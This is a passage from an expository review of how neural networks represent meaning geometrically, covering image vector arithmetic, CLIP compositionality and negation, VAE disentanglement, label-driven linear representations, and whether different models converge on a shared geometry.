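In 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala showed in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* that vector arithmetic also works for pictures of faces. Their generator turned a vector of random numbers into a picture, while a second network was trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They took the vectors that produced pictures of smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral faces, and added those for men with neutral faces. The generator turned the result into pictures of smiling men.

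Vector arithmetic with an image generator avoids one flaw of the word test, because the generator draws a new picture instead of searching for the nearest existing item. But the arithmetic was unreliable with single pictures, so the researchers averaged the vectors of three pictures for each term, and they judged the results by eye. The theories based on PMI don't apply, since the generator wasn't trained to match pairs.

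They do apply to CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) approximated CLIP's vectors for phrases as sums of one vector for each part, such as an adjective and a noun. They also showed that an exact sum requires the parts to be independent of each other given a picture. Korchinski and colleagues assume a similar independence for the attributes of words.

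It is easy to find pictures that break this rule. If the vector for "red car" is **red** + **car**, and the other phrases work the same way, then for every picture

$$f(\text{red car})+f(\text{blue bus})=f(\text{blue car})+f(\text{red bus})$$

because both sides add up the same four vectors. For a photograph of a red car beside a blue bus, the two scores on the left should be high and the two on the right low, which is impossible. Exact sums work for pictures of one object, but they can't record which colour belongs to which object.

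Negation has a similar problem. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the offset from "X" to "not X" in an image–text model. The offsets for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with one another, so the model represents "not" partly as a fixed direction. Ranking pictures by this direction alone put a picture without the concept above one with it about 70% of the time. But the offset is only 31% as long as a typical vector. If the vectors for "X" and "not X" are equally long, their cosine is about 0.95, so a search for "not a dog" will still find mostly dogs.

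The same happens with sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two models that match recordings with descriptions. A negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to its paraphrase. The negated and affirmative versions also ranked recordings similarly, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.94 between their scores. The PMI result suggests that this happens because people mostly describe what they see or hear, so the training data contains few pairs that would teach a model to separate "no dog" from "dog".

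### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is trained without pairs. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. In the simplest version, individual latents need not mean anything, because the encoder can mix them in any reversible way and the decoder can undo the mixing.

In a variational autoencoder, a single latent variable sometimes controls a recognisable factor, such as the angle of a face. The encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a value drawn at random from that distribution. The loss also penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution.

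The explanation starts with a table **J**, in which column *i* records how the picture changes when latent *i* increases slightly. If the decoder is roughly linear near a given point, and σ² is the variance of the error it allows in each pixel, the ideal uncertainty about the latents has the covariance

$$\bigl(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\bigr)^{-1}$$

The standard encoder can only give each latent its own separate spread, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. It fits the ideal best when **J**ᵀ**J** is diagonal too. The off-diagonal entries of **J**ᵀ**J** are the dot products between different columns of **J**, so training favours decoders in which each latent changes the picture in a direction perpendicular to the others. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius found this in 2019, in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

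Allen (2024), in *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, takes the step from perpendicular directions to separate factors. The density of pictures at a point is the density of the latents divided by how much the decoder stretches space there. If the columns of **J** are perpendicular, the total stretch is the product of their lengths s_i, so

$$p(x)=\prod_i\frac{p(z_i)}{s_i}$$

If each length also depends only on its own latent z_i, the density splits into one factor for each latent, and the latents correspond to statistically independent components of the data. This result relies on independence, as the attribute model of words does, but the independence is in the distribution of whole images instead of in co-occurrence counts.

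This can fail when two factors have equally strong effects on the picture, because turning both directions by 45 degrees can leave them perpendicular, and then nothing distinguishes the original pair. Independent components also may not match the concepts people have names for. For example, beards and gender are separate concepts, but they are far from independent in photographs.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a more general limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Pictures alone can't determine the factors behind them, because two independent bell curves of equal width are still two independent bell curves after a rotation, and a decoder can undo the rotation and produce the same pictures. The proof rules out any method that works without extra assumptions. It is compatible with Allen's result, because the restriction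 to separate spreads is an extra assumption that can distinguish the original factors from rotated ones. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, the random starting values and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

### Networks trained on labels

Labels can determine which directions a network learns. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solve a small case exactly. The network's inputs are red and blue squares and circles, and they ask whether the offset from circle to square is the same for both colours. They call the cosine between the two offsets "abstraction", a term from neuroscience.

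Each class's average vector has a part **s** that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour, and a part **i** that depends on the combination. The last is like the "royal × female" pattern that spoils parallelograms in the ratio table. The offset from circle to square is 2(**s** + **i**) for red and 2(**s** − **i**) for blue. If **s** and **i** are perpendicular, the cosine between the offsets is

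$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{i}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}$$

The raw inputs and the labels each have their own ν. For a linear network with one hidden layer, training ends with the hidden layer's ν at the geometric mean of the two:

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Suppose ν is 0.5 for the inputs, so their offsets have a cosine of 0.33. If one label marks whether an item is square and another whether it is red, the labels' ν is 0 and the hidden layer ends with a perfect parallelogram. If each of the four classes has its own label, the labels' ν is 1 and the cosine ends at 0.17, lower than in the inputs. More layers bring the ν of the last hidden layer closer to that of the labels, which lowers the cosine further in the second case. They raise the cosine when the labels' ν is below the inputs' but not zero, since at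 zero a single hidden layer is enough.

The parallelogram can be better during training than at the end. If the weights start very small and the shape pattern is stronger than the combination pattern, shape grows first and the cosine rises almost to 1. The combination pattern then grows too, and the cosine falls. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the cosine stays near 1, so a network that seems to have finished training may still be at this stage. Jiang and colleagues proved that offsets in their model of language eventually align completely, but in this theory offsets do so only if the inputs or the labels have no combination pattern.

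Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to the numbers in each layer. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with two common types of function, this step never improves the alignment and usually weakens it. To test this in larger models, they removed the function from the block just before the vectors they measured. In the image model DINOv3, the alignment for shape improved or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, the alignment measured on translations such as "man" and "hombre" improved for all 18 pairs of languages. Classifiers trained on one set of examples and tested on another became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

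The exact formulas cover only two yes/no concepts and assume that the final layer always fits the labels as well as it can. In small image networks that break these assumptions, the effects of depth and starting weights were still at least in the predicted direction.

### Do different models share one geometry?

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one "shared statistical model of reality". Their argument builds on the PMI result. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then co-occur as often as the two matching descriptions, so both pairs have the same PMI. A contrastive model of pictures and one of text should therefore learn the same dot products, apart from a constant.

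In one example, colour vectors computed from how often colours occur together in pictures had roughly the same layout as those from language models, and both resembled human perception of colour.

For a broader test, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model finds the ten pictures nearest to a given one, a language model finds the ten captions nearest to its caption, and the score is the share of the ten that appear in both lists. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, compared with 0.01 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. They also accept that pictures and text carry different information. For example, a picture can't convey a belief in free speech.

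Part of the agreement reported in this field comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that measures based on all the dot products at once give unrelated models a score above zero, and that this score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For models with 12 and 32 layers, the reported score is the highest of 384, so chance can inflate it. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs and measured the score that remained. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for these global measures. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

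Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree even on neighbours. In a collection of about 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a given picture may have little in common with it, and two models can agree because the collection contains no better matches. When the collection grew to 15 million, the agreement score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall.

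Agreement between image and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. This fits the finding that networks learn the broadest patterns first. On a standard set of labelled photographs, the correlation between the two models' distances was 0.75 using only the three strongest patterns and 0.55 using all of them. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

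The design of the networks may also explain some of their agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The number of dimensions can inflate this measure, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that models can score high without training.

The case for a shared geometry is stronger among text encoders. If two encoders give the same dot products for every pair of texts, one set of vectors is a rotation of the other. It might then be possible to find the rotation from the shapes of the two clouds of points, without knowing which points match. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to translate between encoders using a million passages for each, with none in common. They trained it to produce vectors that a second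 network could not distinguish from real ones, that kept their dot products with one another, and that returned to their starting points when translated back.

The table shows how often the translated vector was closest to the right text among 8,192 candidates. The first two columns of figures are for the same kind of text as the training data.

| Encoders | No translation | Translated | Tweets | Medical records |
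|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the first three rows are impressive for familiar text, because the untranslated vectors were useless. GTE and Stella, both built on BERT, hardly needed a translator. The cosines that Jha and colleagues report are weaker evidence. Vectors translated from Granite to E5 had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct E5 vectors, but a simpler method that almost never found the right text reached 0.83.

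On medical records, most translations between encoders with different designs failed. The translator was trained on search questions and Wikipedia answers, so it may have learned to match the encoders' embeddings only for similar text. The encoders could still share a geometry for medical text, and training a translator on medical records would test that.
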